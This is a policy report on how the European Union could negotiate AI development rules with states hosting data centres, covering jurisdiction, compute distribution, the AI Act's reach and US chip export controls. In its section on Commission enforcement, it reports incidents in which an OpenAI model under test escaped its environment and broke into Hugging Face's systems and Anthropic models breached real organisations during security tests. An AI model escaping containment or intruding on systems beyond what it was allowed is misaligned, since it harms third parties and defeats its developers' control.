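# How a regulatory bloc can negotiate AI development rules with states that host computing power

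## Where AI computing power stands and who controls it

Companies build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models in large data centres. A regulatory bloc, which is a group of states that makes binding rules together and negotiates as one, may want its rules to cover the development of these models wherever it happens. The European Union is the main example. Most of the machines are outside the Union, with the great majority of those in the United States, a smaller share in China, and the rest in places such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, India, Brazil and Norway. If the Union wants companies to follow its rules in those data centres, it needs some kind of agreement with the host governments. Few such agreements exist, and the closest precedents come from other fields, such as tax and data protection.

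According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the Emirati company G42 is building a one-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It is the first phase of a campus that could grow to five gigawatts, though the later phases are only planned. The first 200 megawatts should come on line in 2026, but it is unclear how far the work has got. Suppose, hypothetically, that an American company runs the machines, and an American developer uses them for several months to train a new model and then sells access to it in France and Poland. Which government can set rules for that training?

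The Emirati government can claim authority over AI computing power because of its territory, the American government because of its companies, and the European Union because of its customers. These claims carry different powers, and distinguishing them requires a few terms.

### The basic terms

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation on two numbers. In a training run, software repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

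The size of a training run is the total number of operations (FLOP) in it. European law imposes its heaviest duties for general-purpose models when that total exceeds 10^25. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach it in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, at full speed, though real runs take longer. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) notes that chips that do one kind of task well may do another much worse, so equal totals on different machines need not mean equal work.

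A host state is the state where a large AI data centre stands, whoever owns or uses it. The operator is the company that runs the data centre, and it often comes from another country. The developer is the company that trains the model, and it is frequently not the operator. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips, notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. In the Abu Dhabi example, the operator and the developer are both American, but a French or Japanese developer could rent the same machines.

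Development rules apply while a developer is still building and testing a model. They include duties to notify a regulator of a large training run, assess the model's risks and protect its files from theft. A regulator can check a finished product by buying it, but to check a training run it needs records from the companies involved or access to the building where the run happened.

### Making rules and enforcing them

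More than one state can claim authority over the same conduct. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) takes two principles from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a standard American reference work. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even abroad. In the Abu Dhabi example, the Emirati government can rely on territory, since the chips run on its soil, and Washington can rely on nationality. The Union's best claim is that training a model for its market has substantial effects there.

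A state's power to enforce rules is much narrower than its power to make them. It may declare that its law covers conduct abroad, but its officials may not enter a building, seize records or compel a witness there unless the other state consents. The Union could therefore demand documents from the developer, fine its European business or keep the model off the European market, but it could not send an inspector into the data centre to read the logs without the host state's consent. Richardson and colleagues write that whether a legal claim turns into control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

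Even the United States, home to most of the companies, faces this limit. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement agencies demand data that American companies hold, wherever the servers are. Lehdonvirta and colleagues observe that states find such laws hard to enforce abroad and that other states may contest them. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would have to negotiate claims over foreign data centres with the host governments, as it did after the CLOUD Act. If the operator's home state has to negotiate, a bloc that is home to neither the operator nor the developer has even more reason to do so.

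Every state, small or large, has jurisdiction over its territory, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues consider the most enforceable kind. A host government could, for instance, require an audit of algorithms and data before a training run begins. Norway already requires data centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

Still, the leverage a state gains from hosting has limits. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out that a host does not automatically control the models that foreign companies train on its soil, and that its hardware still depends on foreign suppliers. But they argue that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and bargain with a company that has sunk capital into its territory than with one that serves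 it from another continent. The Union lacks this advantage and would be asking a host to use it on the Union's behalf.

### Three layers of control

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, divides control over compute into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country the data centres' owners come from, and which country the chipmakers come from. Other researchers ask who operates a data centre rather than who owns it, which matters for regulation because the operator keeps the records and can cut off a customer's access.

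#### Territory

Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the first attempt to map public cloud compute for AI by country. They listed every cloud region that six large providers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) offered in October 2023. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centres in one area, and customers choose a region when renting machines. The researchers used the providers' websites and customer interfaces to record which Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, customers could rent in each region. The main ones were the V100 (2017), A100 (2020) and H100 (2023). They also interviewed ten experts from policy, research and the cloud companies.

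They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States. Only nine regions offered the H100, the strongest chip on the list, eight of them in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The researchers used these findings to divide countries into three groups, which later writers have often repeated. The "Compute North" was the United States, China and 15 other countries with A100s or H100s, chips suited to training new models. The "Compute South" was 13 countries with nothing newer than the V100, which is good enough for running models but slow for training them. Every other country belonged to the "Compute Desert", where these providers had no GPUs for rent.

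The census counts regions rather than chips, and the providers treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential. It also leaves out private clusters and the chips that Google designs for itself. The interviewees thought that American regions held more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. If they are right, the count understates the American lead.

It has also become outdated quickly. In October 2023 the UAE had three cloud regions and Norway had one, all without GPUs, so both countries were in the Compute Desert. Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Brazil were in the Compute South, and India was the only one of the six host states named at the beginning in the Compute North. Two and a half years later, Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked the UAE and the United States as the most competitive places in their sample to build an AI data centre.

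Later research in the same line covers nine providers, which together hold roughly 70 percent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that these providers have 225 cloud regions, and that 132 of those regions, in 33 countries, have AI chips. Developers can train models as well as run them in 24 of those countries, up from 17 in the first census. Some of that increase comes from the three added providers.

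According to the interviews, inference works best close to the user because distance adds delay, but developers could usually send training work to distant regions without a serious loss of performance. This matters for negotiation because it gives developers a wide choice of hosts for training.

#### Operators

Richardson and colleagues studied the same data centres by looking at the companies that run them. They searched for projects in 193 countries, leaving out the United States, where American jurisdiction is not in doubt. For each country they put a standard question to Perplexity, an AI search tool, then followed up by hand in news reports, government announcements and industry databases. They recorded nothing directly from the AI summaries. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about 360 billion dollars. They published the study in conference proceedings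 in July 2026, but stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

American companies operated 18 percent of the data centre projects but 48 percent by investment value, because their projects were larger. Among projects with reported AI uses, they operated 27 percent by number and 56 percent by value. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of all projects by number and 5 percent by value. Companies from the host country accounted for 11 percent of the value.

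These numbers are uncertain. Few projects publish their chip counts, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for compute, and they found no operator for 36 percent of the value. The American share would be 84 percent if all of the missing operators were American and 48 percent if none were. Where the operator was known, American firms held about three-quarters of the value. Governments also underreport some projects, especially China's, and counting those would lower the American share.

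Foreign operators from countries other than the United States and China ran 12 percent of the projects, and the companies that appeared most often included the French firms Orange and OVH. Yet the combined value of those projects rounded to zero percent of the total. The United States can influence many data centres abroad by giving orders to its own companies, but the EU has almost no companies through which it could do the same.

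Who operates the computing power varies by host. Norway and Saudi Arabia were two of only five countries with both American and Chinese operators. In India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, more than 10 billion dollars of projects had no identifiable American or Chinese operator. The host government's consent matters more there, because no foreign government has obvious influence over the operator.

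Epoch AI measured who owns the chips rather than who operates the buildings, and got a similar result. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024.

#### Chips

American companies also design most of the chips. Nvidia's products account for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). China's Huawei has a small but growing share. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. In the 775-project sample, every AI project whose GPUs the researchers could identify used American designs.

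The United States can set terms for foreign-owned data centres abroad through export rules that attach conditions to the chips. The European Union has some influence over chip factories, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. That influence does not extend to chips already running in places such as Abu Dhabi.

### How much compute the scattered hosts hold

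Together, the three layers heavily favour the United States. Richardson and colleagues estimated the share of world compute over which Washington could claim authority. They used an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, that 54 percent of world data centre capacity is in the United States. American operators ran 48 percent, by value, of the projects elsewhere. The combined share is 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76 percent, and it rises to about 80 percent for AI data centres alone.

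The United States has a larger share of the world's compute in counts specific to AI. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China had 15 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 below 5 percent. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the newest count, used customs records and production data to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

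The three-quarters and 72 percent figures measure different things, so the small difference between them does not indicate an American decline. The first covers the clusters that Epoch AI could identify, and the second covers all chips by destination. Both are least reliable for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), using the cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little. Smuggling also makes customs records less reliable. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of exports to China.

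According to the October 2026 figures, about 18 percent of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. Deals with scattered hosts could cover at most this share, which includes compute in the Union's own members, Japan, Britain and other rich countries. American companies operate a good part of it. If the 56 percent from the 775-project study applies to this share, the United States has some claim over roughly 82 percent of the world's AI compute, including the 72 percent at home. This estimate is rough because it combines two datasets, but no plausible correction would give the scattered hosts a majority.

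A deal that covers a small share of world compute can still matter, because a developer needs only one large site to train a model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in December 2025, on a little over 200 megawatts. The first phase in Abu Dhabi should begin at about the same power. Even at 10^15 operations a second each, 100,000 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in little more than a day at full speed. War could slow the Abu Dhabi project. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and The National reports that the UAE is reworking its five-gigawatt plan into a network of smaller sites, which would make very large training runs less efficient.

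*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the source of the May 2025 shares, warns that a data centre's location also doesn't show who uses it, because many of the listed systems are available remotely through cloud services. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their compute by renting it remotely, much of it in Southeast Asia. An agreement with Malaysia could therefore bring European development rules to Chinese developers who sell nothing in Europe and whom the Union cannot otherwise reach.

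### No common negotiator

The European Union negotiates for 27 states, but no single body negotiates for the states that host computing power. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia belong to the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), an organisation of six Gulf monarchies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). India, Brazil and Norway belong to neither. The census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues is dated, but it gives an idea of how much members of the same organisation can differ.

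| Host state | Regional body | Cloud regions, October 2023 | Of which with GPUs | Group in the census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | GCC | 3 | 0 | Desert |
| Saudi Arabia | GCC | 2 | 1 | South |
| Qatar | GCC | 2 | 0 | Desert |
| Bahrain | GCC | 1 | 0 | Desert |
| Singapore | ASEAN | 6 | 5 | North |
| Indonesia | ASEAN | 5 | 2 | South |
| Thailand | ASEAN | 3 | 2 | South |
| Malaysia | ASEAN | 1 | 1 | South |
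| Philippines | ASEAN | 1 | 0 | Desert |
| India | Neither | 9 | 3 | North |
| Brazil | Neither | 5 | 1 | South |
| Norway | Neither | 1 | 0 | Desert |

Outside governments have dealt with host states one at a time. In May 2025 the United States struck deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia to let each buy large numbers of advanced chips under security and reporting conditions, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. The American chip rule of November 2026 names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil individually, and ChinaTalk's account of it mentions no role for ASEAN. European governments also deal with hosts individually. France has pursued shared AI infrastructure with the UAE and with India, according to Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*.

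The Forum of Small States is a wider grouping, with 108 countries. When it began in 1992, it had a population limit of 10 million, which excluded India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. Through the Forum, Singapore and Rwanda wrote an AI playbook for small states and presented it at the United Nations in September 2024, but the playbook carries no mandate to bargain over data centres.

The hosts also want different things, so an offer that attracts one government may not interest another. Yew and colleagues describe India and Singapore building their own language models and Brazil working towards its own complete AI industry. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI sovereignty are you buying* compares policies in the Union, Malaysia and India and finds that they aim at different kinds of independence: freedom from outside actors, the capacity to carry out one's own policy, and control over the data,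 compute and capital that cross the border.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a coordinated bloc with a meaningful share of AI infrastructure could gain power similar to that of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. They think even a single-digit percentage of world supply might be enough, if the hosts could credibly threaten to take it offline. Yew and colleagues' study of oil and AI shows a weakness in this comparison. Oil companies have to go where the oil is, but developers can train models in any country with enough chips and power, so a cartel of hosts would lose business to hosts outside it.

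Competition among hosts makes such a bloc even harder to form. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to compare the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In their results, which they call tentative, India ranks fifth and would rise to second if it could build a year faster. The UAE would fall to fourth if the war delayed its projects by a year and a half. With rankings this close, each government has a reason to keep its terms attractive and little reason to let a neighbour negotiate them.

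## What the bloc's own law already reaches abroad

The European Union already regulates some AI training in other countries without asking the host states. Its 2024 AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and go into many different products. The chapter applies to foreign developers that sell in Europe, wherever they train their models. The European Commission, the Union's executive, has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Union has no reason to offer host states anything in exchange for what it can already get through the Act.

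### Who has to comply

Article 2(1) of the Act (unofficial copy in AGORA's *EU AI Act*) covers companies that place general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever they are based. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it there in the course of business, even if customers pay nothing. The Act calls this company the "provider". It is usually the developer, but can also be a firm that had someone else build the model and supplies it under its own name.

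In the Abu Dhabi example, the American developer that sells access in France and Poland is a provider, but the company that runs the data centre is not unless it also sells a model in Europe. The Act's term "operator" covers providers, importers, distributors and others who handle the AI product, but not companies that only rent out machines for training. So a company with no duties under the Act's model rules holds much of the evidence about a training run.

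Two exclusions limit the Act further. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing or development work on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The Union amended the Act in July 2026 but left both exclusions in *Article 2* unchanged.

The Act's duties on model providers affect training, even though Article 2(8), read alone, would seem to put all training out of reach. A company can meet some of these duties only if it prepared for them early. For example, a developer cannot document a training process for which it kept no records. The Act therefore works like a condition of entry, under which a developer owes the Union very little during training but must be able to show what it did if it later wants to sell in Europe.

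### The 10^25 threshold

The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, and can change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

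A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The second condition matters because the largest sites can pass the threshold in little more than a day, so if the two weeks started only at the crossing, a developer could do much more training before it had to notify. Developers plan their compute in advance, so one that has booked a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP knows before training starts that it will cross the threshold, and its two weeks can begin then.

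This is the closest thing in the Act to a duty to announce a training run. It does not help with a developer that has no plans to sell in Europe, or with one that forms such plans only after training ends. The Commission may designate a model without notification, but only once it knows the model exists.

### Duties that reach back into training

| Duty | Article | What it reaches in the development phase |
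|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | 53 | Records of training, testing and evaluation results |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content | 53 | The choice and collection of data |
| Evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks | 55 | Tests during and after training |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | 55 | Risks that come from development as well as from sale and use |
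| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | 55 | Security at the sites that hold the model |

All model providers have the duties in Article 53, with some relief for open-source models. The duties in Article 55 apply only to providers of models with systemic risk.

The security duty extends furthest into a host's territory. For a model stored near Abu Dhabi, the physical infrastructure it covers includes servers there. But the duty falls on the developer, which would have to contract with the operator for guards, locks and access controls. The Commission can ask the developer for the contract, but it cannot inspect the building.

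The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Union published in July 2025, covers the development phase more explicitly. It is voluntary, and the news site Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes its safety chapter, in which signatories promise to assess systemic risks over the model's whole life, including before it reaches the market, and to continue development only if they find those risks acceptable. They also write a report on each model, describing how they have used it to build or test other models and which techniques they plan to use to develop it over the next six months.

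The Code has limited legal force. A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed the Commission's power to approve the Code and give it general validity in the Union. According to the law's preamble, codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity. If a signatory breaks a promise in the Code, the Commission has to base its case on the articles of the Act.

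Article 54 requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the Union before placing a model on the market there, unless the model is open-source and has no systemic risk. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Commission why. The Commission therefore does not have to pursue documents abroad, but the representative has only what the developer gave it.

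### Can market access alone spread the rules?

Some think the Union needs no agreements with host states, because companies will follow its rules everywhere to keep their European customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". In her account, it works best when the people a rule protects cannot move away and when a company cannot cheaply make a separate product for Europe. Both conditions partly hold for AI models, because European customers stay where they are and a large training run is too expensive to repeat for one region. A developer that documents its data and tests its model for Europe has done that work for its other markets too.

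A developer that moves its training from Sweden to Malaysia is still covered by the Act if it sells the model in Europe. Such moves are feasible because distance usually has little effect on training performance. The Act has less influence over developers who can do without European sales for a while. They may release a model in Europe months late, or sell an older one there and keep the strongest for other markets. A move also makes the developer's statements harder to check, even when the Act still covers it.

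The evidence so far does not settle how much the bloc's law changes what developers do abroad. American companies signed the Code, so they accept European rules at least on paper, but several already had safety policies that cover dangerous capabilities and might have done much of the same work anyway. The Brussels effect also does not influence developers who never wanted European customers, such as the Chinese companies that rent chips in Southeast Asia only to serve their home market.

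### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The Commission exercises its powers over model providers through its AI Office. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can ask for access through the interface customers use or for the source code, and it can appoint outside experts. Under Article 93 it can require the provider to comply or reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

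Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above 500 million euros. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 has no such wording, and Article 2(8) suggests the opposite for a company that has not yet entered the market.

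None of these powers lets an official enter a data centre. The July 2026 amendment did give the AI Office the power to carry out inspections concerning AI systems that a company builds on its own model and those on very large online platforms. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records and question staff, but only in the Union. They could therefore visit a foreign developer's office in Paris but not its training site abroad.

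The Commission first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is more likely to have seen the letters because his firm represents model providers. Mondaq reports two sets of questions. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

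The letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company need not answer such a request about AI systems, but Article 91 requires model providers to reply. In October the Commission was reviewing the replies. It has not named the companies, but Arab48 reports that some were Chinese and that the requests were not findings of a breach.

In September a Commission spokesman also said publicly that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, which is its strongest power, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). He had been asked about incidents at OpenAI. Over the summer an OpenAI model under test had escaped its closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) recounts. Anthropic then disclosed that three of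 its models had breached real organisations during security tests. The Commission would not comment on which versions were available in the Union. Its authority depends on whether the models involved were available there, because the incidents happened during testing and the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market.

By early December 2026, published accounts mentioned no fine, formal evaluation or recall. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a fine.

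The Commission can also get information without a host state's permission. People who work for or with a model provider can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints about that model. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a panel of 60 independent experts, who can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. An engineer in Abu Dhabi could use the whistleblower tool, but the Union could not protect that engineer from dismissal or prosecution under Emirati law.

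### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it, and they may never sell it. Researchers call this internal deployment. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for about six months before its release. Safety researchers worry most about a company using its strongest model to help design the next one, because people outside the company may know nothing about it.

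It is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that developers use only internally. Pistillo's memorandum for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examines the arguments on both sides and concludes that it mostly does. California's 2025 law on frontier models, by contrast, explicitly addresses internal use.

The case against coverage rests on the wording of the EU AI Act. For AI systems, Article 2(1) mentions both placing on the market and "putting into service", which includes a company's own use in the Union. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 repeats that exclusion right after stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

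Pistillo replies that companies usually connect a model to tools, data and permissions, which together with the model make an AI system. Under recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but leave out the most capable ones.

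Both sides have to deal with an exception in the same recital. The duties do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and that do not affect people's rights. A model that drafts minutes for in-house meetings would probably be exempt. It is much harder to argue that a model is not essential if it designs the successor the company will sell in Europe.

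The exemption for scientific research could also take such a model out of the Act. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, by analogy with the Union's chemicals law, which limits scientific research to controlled work with less than one tonne of a substance a year. On that reading, a small model built to study how models fail would be exempt, but one that speeds up a company's product development would not. However, the Act does not define scientific research, and other lawyers have looked to the Union's data protection law, which counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) accepts that the Commission might choose a broader definition than the paper proposes.

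Pistillo's reading seems to fit the Act's purpose better, but it would not help much with host states. Each way he finds for the Act to apply requires some link to Europe, such as the company making the system available there, employees using it there, or someone using its output there. A developer could keep its strongest model in the Gulf, allow only staff outside Europe to use it, and stay outside the Act even if he is right.

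### Copyright and training elsewhere

A similar dispute concerns the data that developers copy for training. The Union's copyright rules let rights holders opt out of commercial text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works. Article 53 of the AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. According to recital 106, the duty should apply wherever the copying took place, so that no company gains an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules.

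Abbamonte defends the recital as a condition for entering the market, much like a product standard, and the legal scholars Stieper and Denger take a similar view. Rosati argues that the copying is an essential part of making a model that people use in Europe, so European law can apply to the whole process.

The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais disagrees in *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (Wolters Kluwer). Recitals explain a law's purpose, and the Union's Court of Justice has held that they cannot create duties by themselves. Copyright also applies country by country. If a company copies a book on a server in Malaysia to train a model, Malaysian law governs the copying, even if the company later sells the model in France. Peukert suggests a middle way, in which the duty would depend on whether the developer took material from servers in the Union. Quintais thinks ordinary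 copyright law would already lead to that result.

The dispute is over whether the duty applies to the copying or to the model on sale. Quintais makes the stronger legal argument about the copying, but the Commission can still ask every provider on its market to have a policy. It did so in its August requests, although a company might answer with a policy that covers only copying inside Europe. Quintais prefers voluntary commitments, such as those in a 2024 draft of the Code, under which signatories would respect opt-outs wherever the copying took place. The safety duties have a firmer basis because Article 55 itself covers risks that come from development.

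### Three invented cases

Suppose an American developer trains a model near Abu Dhabi and sells access to it in France and Poland. The Commission can demand documentation, test results, incident reports and security measures from the developer or its representative. It can also test the model and, if necessary, take it off the market. The developer might claim to have used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, but the Commission can still designate the model if the tests show exceptional capabilities. It could not check the compute figure against chip logs or power records, because the data centre operator holds them and has no obligations to the Commission.

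If a Chinese developer trains a model in Malaysia and sells it only in Asia, the Commission can demand nothing from the developer or the data centre. If a company in Singapore then builds a recruitment tool on the model and a European employer uses the tool's results, the EU's AI Act covers the company under Article 2(1)(c) and the employer under Article 2(1)(b). The model's developer would probably remain outside the Act, as long as it had not supplied the model for use in Europe. That may change if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, since free supply can also count as placing on the market. Even then, a developer with no business in Europe would have little reason to fear a fine or a ban.

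A third developer trains a model in Saudi Arabia and uses it only in-house, to write code for its next model. Some of its programmers work in Dublin. On Pistillo's reading, the Commission could demand documents and risk assessments from the developer, because people use the system in the Union. On the opposite reading, it could demand nothing. If the developer moved the Dublin jobs to Riyadh and nobody in Europe used the model's output, the Act would not apply on either reading. The Commission might learn about the in-house model only later, if the developer had signed the Code, sold the next model in Europe and described in its report how that model was built.

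### What only a host state can give

Norway differs from the other hosts because the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement extends much of the Union's market law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The amending regulation is labelled "Text with EEA relevance", and the Act will apply in Norway once those countries adopt it. Article 2(8) would still exclude training from the Act before a model reaches the market.

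The developer's home government could supply some of the missing powers by giving orders to its own company. Without that help, the Union needs the host's consent for the following:

- **Notice of large training runs by developers who do not plan to sell in Europe.** The host could require every operator on its territory to report them.
- **Rules for models used only in house.** The Act covers these uncertainly if there is a link to Europe, and not at all if there is none.
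- **The operator's own records.** Chip logs, power use and customer lists would let a regulator check what the developer claims.
- **Access to the site.** Only the host can let foreign officials in, or send its own inspectors to check the security that Article 55 requires.
- **A power to stop a training run.** The Commission can take a model off the European market, but it cannot order a foreign data centre to switch off the machines.
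- **Protection for local witnesses.** Staff who report a problem to the Commission are still subject to the host's labour and secrecy laws.
- **Copyright rules for copying on the host's soil.** The host could write the European opt-out into its own law, which would end the dispute over recital 106 for data copied there.

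## The terms the United States already sets for host states

The United States already gets information about operators' customers from many host states without a treaty, by attaching conditions to American chips. The Union would have to ask hosts for the same information, among other things. It has to know the American conditions before it negotiates, because a government whose data centres run on American chips is unlikely to sign anything that could put its next shipment at risk.

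### How a chip licence reaches a data centre abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which advanced technology needs an export licence. Its rules also cover sales from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. The data centre equipment they cover includes certain GPUs and anything that contains them, some high-bandwidth memory and certain servers, according to *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

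BIS's foreign direct product rule applies American rules to chips made abroad if they have certain links to the United States. It can cover chips made in Taiwan even if they never pass through the United States. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a chip stays under those rules even after a foreign company builds it into its own server.

The United States can get around much of the limit on enforcing rules abroad because it can punish a company that sells chips without a licence and refuse permission for later sales. Hosts also cannot easily switch to Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Huawei chips risks breaking American export rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

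Until November 2026, the need for a licence depended mainly on where the chips went and who bought them. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries to which sellers needed a licence to ship advanced GPUs. Sellers also needed one to supply companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo (the "listed countries"). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that the requirement covers these companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. But Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on chips in someone else's data centre, and many did so in Southeast Asia.

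### From country tiers to separate deals

The Biden administration tried to set terms for the whole world with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with different terms for three tiers of countries. Eighteen partners could buy without a licence, most other countries could buy up to a national cap, and the listed countries could expect a refusal.

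Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists Norway as a partner, but not the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, India or Brazil. It lists only ten of the Union's 27 members, including France and Germany but not Poland or Austria. The American rule would have put the Union's members in two classes, even though the Union makes trade policy as one.

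The rule also let data centre companies from the United States or a partner country build in most of the world under a single standing authorisation, if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries. The only part of the rule that applied to models themselves controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the numbers that training produces.

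BIS never enforced any of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It then negotiated with individual governments, and in May 2025 Saudi Arabia and the UAE agreed to invest in the United States in return for chips. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* cites reports that the licences required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home.

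In July 2026 BIS wrote the Emirati terms into its regulations, describing them as consistent with the May 2025 framework between the United States and the UAE (BIS 2026). Sellers need a licence to ship advanced chips to the UAE unless the recipient and every user are on an approved list. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) names as approved the Emirati government, eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and two Emirati companies, G42 and its cloud company Core42.

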